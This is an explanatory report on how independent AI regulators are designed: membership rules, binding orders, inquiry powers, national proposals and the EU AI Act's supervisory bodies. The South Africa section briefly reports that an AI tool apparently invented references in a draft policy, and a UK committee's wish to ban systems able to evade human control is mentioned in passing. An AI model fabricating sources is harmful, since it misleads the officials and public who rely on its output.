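# Independent AI regulators: membership rules, binding directions and inquiry powers

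## What membership rules, binding directions and inquiry powers are

An independent regulator is a public body that supervises a field under its own law and takes no orders from ministers on individual decisions. Data protection authorities, energy regulators and broadcasting commissions are common examples. In *The governance of sector regulators*, the OECD traces the type to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created in 1887 partly to correct abuses by the railways. Britain set up new independent regulators in the 1980s and 1990s as it privatised its utilities, and other countries copied the model.

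Governments are now deciding whether artificial intelligence needs regulators of this kind, and most have so far done much less than create one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models). Only 22 percent of the provisions it found are in binding law. A government that wants to go further has to decide who sits on the regulator, whether that body can give orders (to ministries as well as companies), and what it can force people to disclose. Legislatures have been answering the same questions for older commissions for more than a century, and most of the vocabulary comes from those commissions.

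### Four kinds of independence

A regulator can be independent in some ways and not in others. The European Union's personal data law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), protects the independence of the authorities that enforce it in four ways. A country's parliament, government, head of state or an independent body appoints the members through a transparent procedure, for terms of at least four years. The country can dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, a type of limit called for-cause removal. The authority has a separate public budget and chooses its own staff. Its members may not seek or take instructions from anybody.

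American lawyers use "independent" more narrowly. The law firm Paul, Weiss defines an independent agency as one whose top officials the president cannot remove for political reasons. The Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). *Institutional Arrangements*, from the online reference work Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation, argues that a regulator has reason to serve politicians' short-term interests if a president or a ministry can dismiss it at will. But elected governments also use appointment, removal and funding to make sure that a regulator follows settled policy, so a country that maximises all the protections loses some of that control.

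Most regulators are independent in some respects and not in others. The *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report 2009* drew on answers from 175 agencies in 88 countries. The typical agency was formally independent, with a board on fixed five-year terms, but politicians could give it policy instructions, open an inquiry into it and control its budget. The OECD's 2018 data on 163 regulators in 47 countries suggest that budgets are a weak point, because funding tends to be set annually and a displeased government can soon cut it.

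The OECD's average independence score for utility regulators barely changed between 2018 and 2023, going from 4.11 to 4.14 on a scale of 0 to 6, and independent panels help to nominate the leaders of only 46 percent of them. The more independent regulators also tend to have more accountability measures, which should somewhat ease worries that they answer to nobody. But the scores measure governance arrangements, and a regulator with every safeguard can still do what the minister wants. For this reason, an earlier OECD report (2016) looked at how regulators build a "culture of independence" through staffing, financing and their dealings with stakeholders.

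The EU's 2024 AI Act has less demanding rules for regulators than the GDPR. Under *Article 70*, as published by the European Commission, national AI authorities must act independently, impartially and without bias, and must have enough qualified staff. The article does not specify who appoints their members, on what grounds a government may dismiss those members, or whether the authorities get their own budget.

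### Composition quotas

A composition quota is a legal rule that reserves or limits seats on a body, and each kind guards against a different danger.

A party limit caps how many members may belong to one political party. At the FTC the cap is three of the five commissioners, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The limit is meant to stop a president from filling the whole board with allies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave a wider rationale, that Congress created such agencies to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise and technical knowledge, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. However, the president still chooses every member and can look for agreeable members of the other party.

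An appointment share prevents any single office from picking the whole board by dividing the right to choose members among several authorities. In South Korea, for example, the president and the National Assembly each choose some of the broadcasting regulator's members. Either may still be able to hold up the board by not naming anyone.

Reserved expert seats are meant to ensure that a board can follow technical arguments and that one profession's blind spots don't go unnoticed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a small body, expressly not a regulator, that would judge in public whether answers about who controls frontier AI hold up. Its five seats would go to an AI safety researcher, a lawyer or supervisor, an institutional investor, someone from an industry that deploys AI, and someone from a field with a long practice of holding people to account, such as public health.

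Caps on industry ties guard against capture, where a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises. The European Union's GDPR bars members of data protection authorities from holding any incompatible occupation, paid or unpaid, during their term. Many countries also require a cooling-off period before a departing official can join the industry.

Nationality quotas stop one country from dominating a shared institution. The AI Act's European AI Board has one representative per member state, so Malta has as many seats as Germany. Another kind of quota reserves seats for interest groups. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes an advisory forum with places for industry, start-ups, smaller firms and civil society. This is meant to ensure that at least some of the people affected by a decision have had a chance to contest it. Sex quotas guard against a board made up almost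 entirely of one sex. Kenya's 2010 constitution sets the principle that no more than two-thirds of the members of any elected or appointed public body should be of the same gender.

These aims can conflict, because a job at an AI company disqualifies a person under one rule and qualifies them under another. The people who know frontier models best have often worked for the firms that build them. The EU deals with this by putting the interest groups in a forum that only advises. A seat also gives its holder no more influence than the body's powers allow. Researchers cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service describe even the AI Board's tasks as limited to advice and coordination.

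### From recommendations to penalties

A recommendation is the mildest measure a regulator can issue, a finding or proposal that the recipient may lawfully decline. Recommendations sometimes work well. Denmark's National Audit Office found that seven of twelve critical government IT systems were insufficiently secure, and the government then proposed more money to protect them, according to Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Independent Supervisory Bodies* (2024). The office's high reputation helps its recommendations succeed.

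A stronger power lets the addressee decline but requires a reply, usually in writing and with reasons. The US transport secretary must reply in this way to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. A duty to reply makes refusals visible and gives journalists and legislators something to quote. The European Union's GDPR has a similar rule for cross-border cases. The lead authority must take "utmost account" of a draft decision from the authority that raised the case, but need not adopt it.

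A binding direction is an order that its addressee must obey unless a court sets it aside, so anyone who wants to disobey it has to go to court. Whether an instruction is binding can matter a great deal, as it did when South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled on the remedies of the Public Protector, the national ombudsman. The strongest directions are backed by penalties. A data protection authority, for example, can order a company to bring its data processing into compliance by a set date, or ban the processing, and can impose a fine in addition to the order or instead of it.

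The wording of a statute is a poor guide to how binding a power is. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, but the Act provides for fines, as Schwab and colleagues note. If a provider offers safety commitments during talks, the Commission can also make them binding by decision. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed in Japan said that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", whatever its legal status.

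*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this problem by scoring legal force separately from detail. Its five steps run from an informational document, through voluntary guidelines and rules that bind only in a narrow area such as government procurement, to a statute with strong penalties. A long and precise document can still be on the second step. The scale grades the written text, so it would miss the Japanese kind of obedience.

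### Giving orders to the state

A company that receives an order can comply, pay the penalty or go to court. The company risks losing its owners' money, and the regulator can often take away something it needs, such as permission to sell a product.

A state organ (a ministry, agency, regional government or other body that exercises public power), by contrast, has its own legal mandate, which may require it to keep running the service the regulator wants stopped. It spends money that parliament approved for particular purposes, so it may have no lawful way to pay for the better system the regulator has ordered. Its political head answers to parliament or to voters, and may sit in cabinet with the colleague who decides the regulator's next budget. Fines have little effect because they mostly move public money between accounts.

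The European Union's GDPR puts public authorities under the same regulators as companies, but it exempts courts acting in their judicial capacity and lets each country decide whether regulators may fine public bodies. Article 70 of the AI Act names a separate regulator for the EU's own institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor.

A government can also bind its own agencies directly. Schwab and colleagues report that New South Wales issued a circular making its AI assessment framework mandatory for agencies, with no outside regulator involved. This is quick, and agencies have little room to argue with an instruction from their own hierarchy, but the leaders of that hierarchy can also withdraw it.

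### Inquiry powers

Inquiry powers are legal powers to compel documents, testimony, inspection or technical access. A body without them can only request these things. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit.

Under the AI Act's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission can require a model's provider to hand over the technical documentation it has to keep, plus anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. These documents are of limited use because they are largely the company's own account of itself. A power to take sworn testimony lets an investigator ask the people who wrote them what they knew, and those people risk prosecution if they lie. Australian royal commissions have this power. The GDPR's list of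 investigative powers does not include it, though member states may add to the list. The list does include entry and inspection, which covers access to premises and to the data-processing equipment inside.

Technical access is the newest inquiry power, and it matters more for AI than for most industries because a model's behaviour is hard to judge from paperwork. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model through an API (an interface for sending it queries) or other means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can use this power only if documents have proved insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers on the scale of the whole EU. Its demand must state the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal. According to the European Commission, national market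 surveillance authorities, which check AI systems on the market, can also access providers' documentation, data sets and source code.

The power to investigate does not by itself let a regulator order changes, and careful statutes grant the two powers separately. The GDPR has one list of investigative powers, another of corrective powers and a third of authorisation and advisory powers. The AI Act covers evaluating a model in one article and restricting it in the next.

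Many governments have set up AI bodies that can evaluate but not enforce. Of nine bodies that Schwab and colleagues classed as dedicated AI regulators, five have no enforcement powers: the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes. "Regulator" is a loose label for these five, since their governments set them up to measure. Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can act on what it finds.

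One argument for the separation is that people may talk more freely to an investigator who cannot punish them. Someone else then has to receive the findings and act on them, but fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions in the same study require anyone to share the results with a named authority.

### Four questions for any commission

Two regulators with nearly identical statutes can behave very differently, partly because of who can block their decisions, who must obey them and who checks compliance. A minister may have a veto, a minority of members may be able to block a decision by staying away from the vote, or a court may suspend the order. A law may bind companies but only let the regulator advise ministries. An order that nobody follows up is close to a recommendation, and the regulator may lack the staff to check compliance or may have to rely on reports from the body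 it has just ordered to change.

Most boards have a quorum, the number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid, so an authority that delays appointments can disable a regulator without changing its powers. Vacancies can also defeat a composition quota. After March 2025 the FTC had only two of its five commissioners, both Republicans, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). That was within the party limit, which caps the members of one party but does not require any from the other.

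## Proposed AI regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom, Kenya and South Africa

### The United States

In the US House of Representatives, Democrats Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo and Republican Ken Buck introduced the *National AI Commission Act* (2023), which would have set up a temporary commission of 20 members, "of whom 10 shall be appointed by each party". This would have guaranteed both parties seats, which the FTC's party limit does not do.

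The president would have chosen eight members, and the Republican and Democratic leaders in the House and the Senate would have chosen three each. To keep the parties even, the opposing party's leaders in the two chambers would each have submitted five names, and the president would have had to take two from each list as part of the eight. Under a Democratic president, Republicans would therefore have had ten of the twenty members, six chosen by their leaders and four picked by the president from their leaders' lists. The president could still have picked the most pliable candidates, but only from those lists.

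The bill also required every member to have a background in at least one of four areas: computer science or technical AI work, civil society, industry and the workforce, or government (including national security). No background could "constitute a majority of Members", which limited each to ten of the twenty seats. This cap keeps any one group from outvoting the rest, but it does not guarantee any group a seat. Ten members from industry and ten from government would have satisfied it, even with no computer scientist among them. The bill did not explain how to count someone with two backgrounds, such as an engineer who had worked at an AI company, though many candidates in this field have more than one.

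The bill's membership rules were careful, but the commission would have had very little power. The bill required federal agencies to give it information on request, but set no penalty for refusing and put no duty on companies. If the commission could not get the documents or testimony it needed, it would have had to notify the relevant congressional committees and "appropriate investigative authorities". Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but the commission would have depended on their willingness to act. It could not have directed an agency to do anything. Its main product would have been a report recommending a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework" and addressing whether the country could feasibly have a body to oversee powerful general-purpose systems.

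A party leader could also have put off the deadline for the commission's first report indefinitely by leaving one seat empty. Members were to take their seats within 45 days of the law's passage, but the report was due six months after the appointment "of all Members", even though the bill provided that a vacancy would not affect the commission's powers. A final report was due six months after the first and a follow-up within another year, after which the commission would have dissolved. The House referred the bill to its science committee, and the bill is now defunct.

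Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, argues in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (September 2026) that the United States needs a permanent regulator now, without a study phase first. He sketches one in sixteen short points that he calls "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative". It would have a chair and probably five members, because a group deliberates more than a single head and brings in more perspectives. Sunstein does not mention party limits, professional backgrounds or who would appoint the members.

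Sunstein would like the commission to be independent but doubts that Congress can make it so, because in his words the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* has thrown independent agencies "into the constitutional garbage heap", with an exception for the Federal Reserve. As a fallback, he suggests the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. He concedes that nobody could enforce this. The promise would make it politically harder to fire a commissioner, but it would be weakest when a president most wanted to remove someone, and it would not bind a successor.

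Sunstein's proposed commission would have much stronger powers than those in the 2023 bill. It would have "investigatory and factfinding authority" and could require periodic disclosures and reports from AI companies. It could write binding rules and impose civil penalties, both subject to review by the courts. It could also issue emergency rules and orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". American agencies can already skip the usual public consultation on a new rule if they have good cause, but Sunstein thinks an explicit emergency power would be better. He leaves open whether companies should need a licence and whether they should pay for the regulator. The licensing question matters most because it determines whether a company needs permission before it releases a model or can release it unless the commission finds a reason to stop it.

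The proposal offers much less on the government's own use of AI. Sunstein's commission might have to consult the secretaries of defense and state and the White House budget director in certain cases, but this duty would not require their departments to follow the commission's directions. Sunstein does not discuss what should happen if the commission is concerned about a system that belongs to the Pentagon.

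Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, thinks Congress is not ready to design a regulator. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (October 2026), she proposes a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. Its members would include the congressional leaders of the technology, commerce and national security committees, former officials, representatives of the public interest and of business (including AI developers), and independent experts. Including serving legislators would let the people who would have to pass the law help write the advice. However, Baird does not specify the number of seats or each group's share of them, so developers could have more weight than anyone else with technical knowledge.

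Baird does not mention subpoenas or any other inquiry power. One of her precedents, the 9/11 Commission, had subpoena power. Another suggests that a group can work without it. In 2002 the Markle Foundation, which Baird used to run, convened a private task force that took six months to produce a plan for sharing intelligence, and by her account agencies began to carry it out. But that task force was redesigning how agencies shared information, while an AI commission would also need to know what companies have seen inside unreleased models. Companies that are, as Baird puts it, sounding the alarm may volunteer much of this information, but they would choose what to disclose.

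She wants independent reviewers embedded in companies and a government safety review "right away", without waiting for the commission. She therefore disagrees with Sunstein mostly about the order of steps. He would create the regulator and have it report on risks within 90 days, while she would have the report first and let Congress decide what to create.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute "has no statutory power", according to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the announcement of its September report. A developer breaks no law by refusing to give the institute a model, or by ignoring the results after handing one over.

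The committee is better placed in this respect than the institute. According to the front matter of its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it has at most six members from each House, needs two from each for a quorum, and can examine witnesses and require people to submit documents. But it cannot test a model, and nobody has to follow its conclusions.

The existing regulators have some of the missing powers, within limits. In February 2026 the committee questioned officials from Ofcom, the communications regulator; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member, asked whether any of them could refuse approval to a new AI product. The transcript, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), records that the equality commission has no such power. William Malcolm of the ICO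 said that organisations must consult his office about higher-risk data processing, but that it has "no veto as such". He also said new legislation would let the ICO demand technical reports and, for the first time, compel witnesses. These inquiry powers apply only where a system processes personal data.

The committee wants one independent body with a statutory basis. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists what it could do:

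- test and evaluate AI systems, and approve high-risk uses in advance;
- prohibit a launch or deployment, or order a system off the market, where it finds unacceptable risks;
- publish mandatory codes of practice and penalise those who break them;
- order remedies in individual cases, at a cost people can afford.

The committee would also establish the AI Security Institute in law and require developers of powerful models to submit new models to it. Britain would then have two bodies with a legal role in testing, and a bill would have to specify which body's result counts if they disagree.

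*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee also wants to ban very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence, that risk "widespread and very serious harm", including systems able to evade human control. The regulator would have to make the very difficult judgement of when a model under development had become such a system. The committee's report contains 20 formal recommendations and 39 conclusions but no draft clauses, so whoever drafts the bill would have to word the test for this.

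The committee's announcement does not specify who would sit on the new body, who would choose them, or whether the body could give orders to ministries. Much of what alarmed the committee was done by public authorities, including the profiling of prisoners and the scanning of faces in public places. A power to prohibit a system's deployment would presumably stop a police force from using it as well as a company from selling it. But the announcement describes powers "to hold AI providers to account", which may not cover a department that buys a lawful system and uses it badly, because the department is not a provider.

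Existing regulators showed little enthusiasm for a new body. Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which do great good and great damage and have their own regulator in every developed country. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom replied that AI may be closer to electricity, which has so many uses that governments mostly regulate it sector by sector. He told the committee that Ofcom has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and that it would want any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise to it. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality commission, said the government should first fund the regulators it has. Her commission's budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35 percent cut over ten years.

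Regulators have an interest in keeping their remits, but the point about money is good, and a new regulator could be underfunded too. Stephenson also gave the best evidence for creating a new body. She said that health care is well regulated and social security much less so. When the tax authority used AI to look for parents claiming child benefit after leaving the country, 63 percent of those it identified had not left permanently. More money for sector regulators does little for a sector that hardly has a regulator, and in this case the body at fault was part of the state.

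In November a second parliamentary committee called for a regulator, but divided responsibilities differently. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models or any power to stop unsafe development. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend services.

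Separating testing from enforcement may help the institute keep its working relations with the laboratories, which have so far given it access voluntarily. Letting ministers set the thresholds is harder to judge. It gives a very political decision to people whom voters can remove, and a regulator can still be independent when it applies a threshold that someone else has set. However, a minister who dislikes a particular decision could in effect overrule it by changing the threshold, unless the law made such changes slow and public.

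The government has accepted neither plan. In July 2024 it promised legislation on the most powerful models, but no AI bill has appeared. It also missed the 14 November 2026 deadline for its reply to the human rights committee. Ten campaigners and academics complained to the prime minister about the delay in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). In September the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), had written to the business committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

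Statements since then suggest that ministers prefer persuasion. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. The Budget had allocated another £500 million to frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The money should improve the institute's work, but companies would still be free to refuse its help.

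Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's main argument against compulsion in early December. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports his view that the frontier companies are mostly American and Chinese, and that if Britain forced them to submit to testing, it might lose access to their models and be left with "no one to regulate". This is a serious objection to some of the proposed powers. A British order to pause a training run in California would be very hard to enforce, and companies could leave Britain more easily than the EU, a larger market whose AI Act already includes a power to demand access. But the business committee's answer is also reasonable. It says work on an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home, and much of the risk arises where British organisations use the models.

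The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, wants a regulator for the British state's own use of AI, and the argument about access is weakest against this kind of regulator. Its report *AI and the Public Sector* (2026) proposes an authority that is independent of government and industry, has enforcement powers and answers to Parliament. The group argues that a government cannot credibly oversee its own AI while promoting the technology and signing contracts with the suppliers, and that courts consider only individual cases. Three MPs, one each from Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens, contributed forewords, according to the group's *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*.

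The authority could stop a public body from deploying a system, enforce audits and perhaps oversee AI purchases. A department with permission to use a system for one task would have to apply to the authority again before using it for another. High-risk systems would need fresh approval after a set period, under what Open Rights Group calls a sunset clause.

These two devices partly solve the problem of giving orders to a ministry that has to keep a service running. Refusing a system before deployment doesn't interrupt any service. Under the sunset clause, the department must make the case for its system or lose permission, whereas normally a harmful system keeps running until the regulator builds a case against it. However, an overloaded or underfunded authority would hold up useful systems along with harmful ones. It might also find it awkward to let an approval lapse once a benefits office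 depended on the software.

The proposal's membership rules are loose. The authority "should ideally include experts across a range of disciplines", and affected people, civil society and academics would have ways to take part. The section on institutional reform does not specify the number of seats or who would fill them. This omission matters because the authority is meant to resist the government, and ministers in Britain usually appoint the heads of public bodies. The section also does not mention any power to summon officials. An audit can establish what a system does, but finding out who knew it was failing generally requires witnesses.

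### Kenya and South Africa

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 would put a single commissioner in charge instead of a board. The commissioner could both investigate, by carrying out inspections and summoning people, and issue enforcement notices. Decisions would be quick because they wouldn't need a quorum or a majority vote. But the appointment would be extremely important, because if the commissioner were friendly to the government, there would be no other members to dissent.

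The bill gives different interests representation on an advisory committee, whose members can raise objections with the commissioner but cannot block decisions. Kenya's two-thirds gender principle cannot apply to an office held by one person, so it could affect only the committee's membership.

A regulator can serve an enforcement notice on a ministry only if the law covers ministries. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 already does this for data protection by including public authorities in its definition of a data controller, so the data commissioner can serve notices on them.

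South Africa's draft national AI policy of April 2026, by contrast, proposed spreading the work across seven new institutions, including a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulatory authority. Separate bodies can specialise, and a government that captures one does not automatically control the others. But each needs its own budget, leaders and technical staff, and all seven would have been recruiting from the same small pool of experts. Citizens would also have had to work out which body to take a complaint to.

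The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft within weeks, before its design was properly debated, because its reference list included works that do not exist. These were apparently invented by an AI tool and never checked. The withdrawal embarrassed the department, but it is not evidence for or against having seven institutions.

### Which designs combine all three features

None of the designs clearly combines fixed membership rules, binding orders to state organs and compulsory inquiry powers. The Open Rights Group's authority comes closest, but its mix of experts is a goal, not a requirement, and its inquiry powers centre on audits. Detailed membership rules tend to belong to bodies that only advise, such as the commission in the 2023 bill and Kenya's committee. This may be because most of the stronger proposals are still outlines, and because a quota is easier to agree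 on when the seats carry little power.

| Design | Who sits | Orders it could give | Inquiry powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission Act (US, defunct) | 20 members, ten from each party; no professional background in the majority | None; recommends to Congress and the president | Agencies must supply information; no subpoena |
| Sunstein's commission (US) | Probably five members; no quota | Rules, penalties and emergency orders; only consultation with departments | Fact-finding; compulsory company reports |
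| Baird's commission (US) | Legislators, former officials, interest groups, developers and experts; no set shares | None; advises Congress | None mentioned |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights (UK) | A single independent body | Can block or withdraw systems, presumably including those that public bodies use | Testing; developers must submit powerful models to the AI Security Institute |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (UK) | A regulator separate from the AI Security Institute | Can pause training, forbid deployment and suspend services | Independent checks of safety claims, with access for evaluators |
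| Open Rights Group (UK) | Experts from several disciplines; no set number | Can stop public bodies from deploying a system | Compulsory audits |
| Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 (Kenya) | One commissioner; interest groups on an advisory committee | Enforcement notices | Inspection and summons |

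## The EU AI Act's bodies and Ireland's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act is already law, and it divides supervision between the European Commission and the member states. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning finished products and services such as a program that ranks job applicants. A scientific panel of outside experts advises the AI Office and can warn it about a dangerous model.

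Much of the Act became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026), a briefing by an Irish law firm. The Commission and the national authorities can now enforce the bans on certain practices, most of the transparency rules and some of the rules for general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk systems, which will be a large part of the national authorities' work, start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by safety law. In July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus set those later dates and centralised enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models in the Commission's AI Office.

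The AI Office's staff are Commission officials who answer to a commissioner, so it is not an independent regulator in the usual sense. It also has no board, so a composition quota would have no seats to apply to. The Commission does not take orders from national governments, which should help if a government wants to protect its own country's AI company. But the Commission also has an industrial policy. McCann FitzGerald report that in July 2026 the AI Office published expert recommendations on strengthening Europe's frontier AI, focusing on competitiveness, sovereignty and security. If a European company built a frontier model, the AI Office would have to decide whether to restrict a model that the Commission wanted to succeed.

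### The scientific panel

Unlike the AI Office, the panel has rules on its composition. Article 68 of the AI Act requires its members to have up-to-date expertise and to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The Commission chooses all the members and must ensure "fair gender and geographical representation", which sets no minimum for either sex. Implementing Regulation 2025/454 allows up to 60 members and reserves most of the places for Europeans.

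The independence rule strictly limits industry ties, so it excludes many of the people who know frontier models best. The nationality rule shrinks the pool of candidates further, because most frontier developers are based outside the EU. But the panel's main power is to allege that a company's model is dangerous, and a company could easily dismiss that allegation if it came from a competitor's employee.

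### From an alert to an order

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also send one if it suspects that a model belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" class, which carries extra duties, but has not been classified that way. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. The panel cannot force a company to supply those facts, but it can ask the Commission to demand information on its behalf. If the Commission refuses, the panel has to rely on published research, its members' own tests and information that people volunteer.

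After receiving an alert, the Commission may investigate once it has informed the European AI Board. Before the Commission formally requests documents and other information under Article 91, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the company. The company can be fined if its answer to the request is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

An alert matters most at the next stage, the evaluation of the model itself under Article 92. The Commission can investigate systemic risk without first finding the documents insufficient, and the article names a qualified alert as a particular reason to do so. A well-argued alert can therefore lead quickly to testing. The outside experts who do the testing can include members of the panel.

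Under Article 93, the Commission can restrict or recall a model, or require its provider to comply with its duties under the Act or reduce a risk. It can require risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a measure, withholds documents or refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

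| Step | Who decides | Who can decline or object |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Scientific panel | The panel is free not to send one |
| Opening an inquiry | Commission | The Commission may take no action; the Board must hear of an inquiry first but cannot stop it |
| Demand for information (Article 91) | Commission | The provider must answer or risk a fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting the Board | The Board can advise against it; the provider must give access or risk a fine |
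| Measures (Article 93) | Commission | The provider can offer commitments instead, or refuse and risk a fine |

The provider has little freedom to refuse, but the Commission has a great deal, because it "may" use each of its powers but does not have to. An alert therefore works like a recommendation. This is defensible, since 60 scientists should not be able to take a product off the market by themselves. But the Commission might set aside a sound alert to avoid upsetting a trading partner, and the panel has no way to take the matter further.

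On 31 July 2026 the Commission opened a separate complaints channel for "downstream" providers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model. These providers often need information from the model's developer to meet their own obligations. They might notice faults early because they use the model every day, but they may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

McCann FitzGerald advised model providers in August to prepare for requests for information, but did not report that the Commission had made any. This is little evidence of whether the powers are working, because a structured dialogue can stay private and the Commission may get what it wants without a formal demand.

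### National authorities and their independence

Article 70's duty of independence applies to "national competent authorities". The AI Act uses this term only for market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the organisations that certify high-risk systems. The duty does not apply to a body that does neither job, even if the government calls it an AI office.

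Ireland decided in March 2025 to have its existing regulators supervise AI, each in its own field. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a parliamentary library briefing by Lynch and Davis (2026), records that Ireland had fifteen competent authorities by September. They include the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the media regulator and the railway regulator. These supervisors already know their industries, such as banking or rail, but each authority needs some AI expertise of its own.

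Two of the fifteen are ministers. The Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025) designate the minister for enterprise as a competent authority, and the minister for transport is also on the list. It is hard to see how a minister can be independent of the government, even if officials do the daily work. The Health Service Executive, also on the list, runs much of the public health system and could end up supervising the kind of technology its own hospitals use. Article 70 does not forbid either arrangement.

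Article 77 gives a second group of public bodies, those that protect fundamental rights, a right to see documents. Ireland has named nine, including the Human Rights and Equality Commission, the Ombudsman and the Ombudsman for Children. As Lynch and Davis quote the article, each can "request and access any documentation created or maintained under this Regulation" if it needs the documents to do its job. The right covers certain high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and border control. The state is the main user in some of these areas, so the article could help an ombudsman investigate a ministry. There will be few documents to request until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

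If the documents do not settle the matter, the rights body can ask a market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system. Under Article 77, the authority "shall organise the testing". Ireland's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* has weaker wording. Under section 59, the authority must "consider" the request and tell the rights body "the actions it proposes to take". It has to organise the tests only if it has itself proposed that they are needed, so it could decline. A rights body would have a good argument in court that EU law prevails, but making it would take time and money.

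### How the Irish Office lost its supervisory role

In February 2026 the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), a detailed outline of the planned law, proposed a new body to coordinate the fifteen authorities. Its legal name is Oifig IS na hÉireann, the AI Office of Ireland. The outline would have made it both a market surveillance authority and the country's "single point of contact", the body that deals with the Commission and the public on AI Act matters.

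The June bill kept the Office's role as contact point but dropped its market surveillance designation, according to Mondaq's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026). The practical loss was smaller than the title suggests. According to the notes to the February outline, the Office would have had no sector of its own to supervise, and the designation was a technical step that would let it serve as the contact point.

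Article 70(2) of the AI Act requires each country to choose its single point of contact from among its market surveillance authorities. According to Mondaq, Ireland would not comply unless its AI Office were designated as one. Without that designation, the Office's independence would also depend entirely on Irish legislation, because EU law requires only competent authorities to be independent. Spain avoided both problems by creating one agency, AESIA, that is both a market surveillance authority and the contact point.

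Parliament did not correct the problem. No amendments passed, which is somewhat unusual, according to Mondaq's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed Into Law* (2026). The government was in a hurry because it needed the Office to exist by 1 August to meet the EU's deadlines. The bill had its first full debate in the Dáil, the lower house, on 24 June and finished there on 30 June (Chartered Governance Institute, 2026). The president signed it on 21 July. A joint committee had held hearings on the outline on four days between February and May, but it had not yet published its report when Lynch and Davis wrote their briefing the day before the debate. Lynch and Davis had planned a detailed comparison with other countries' structures but ran out of time.

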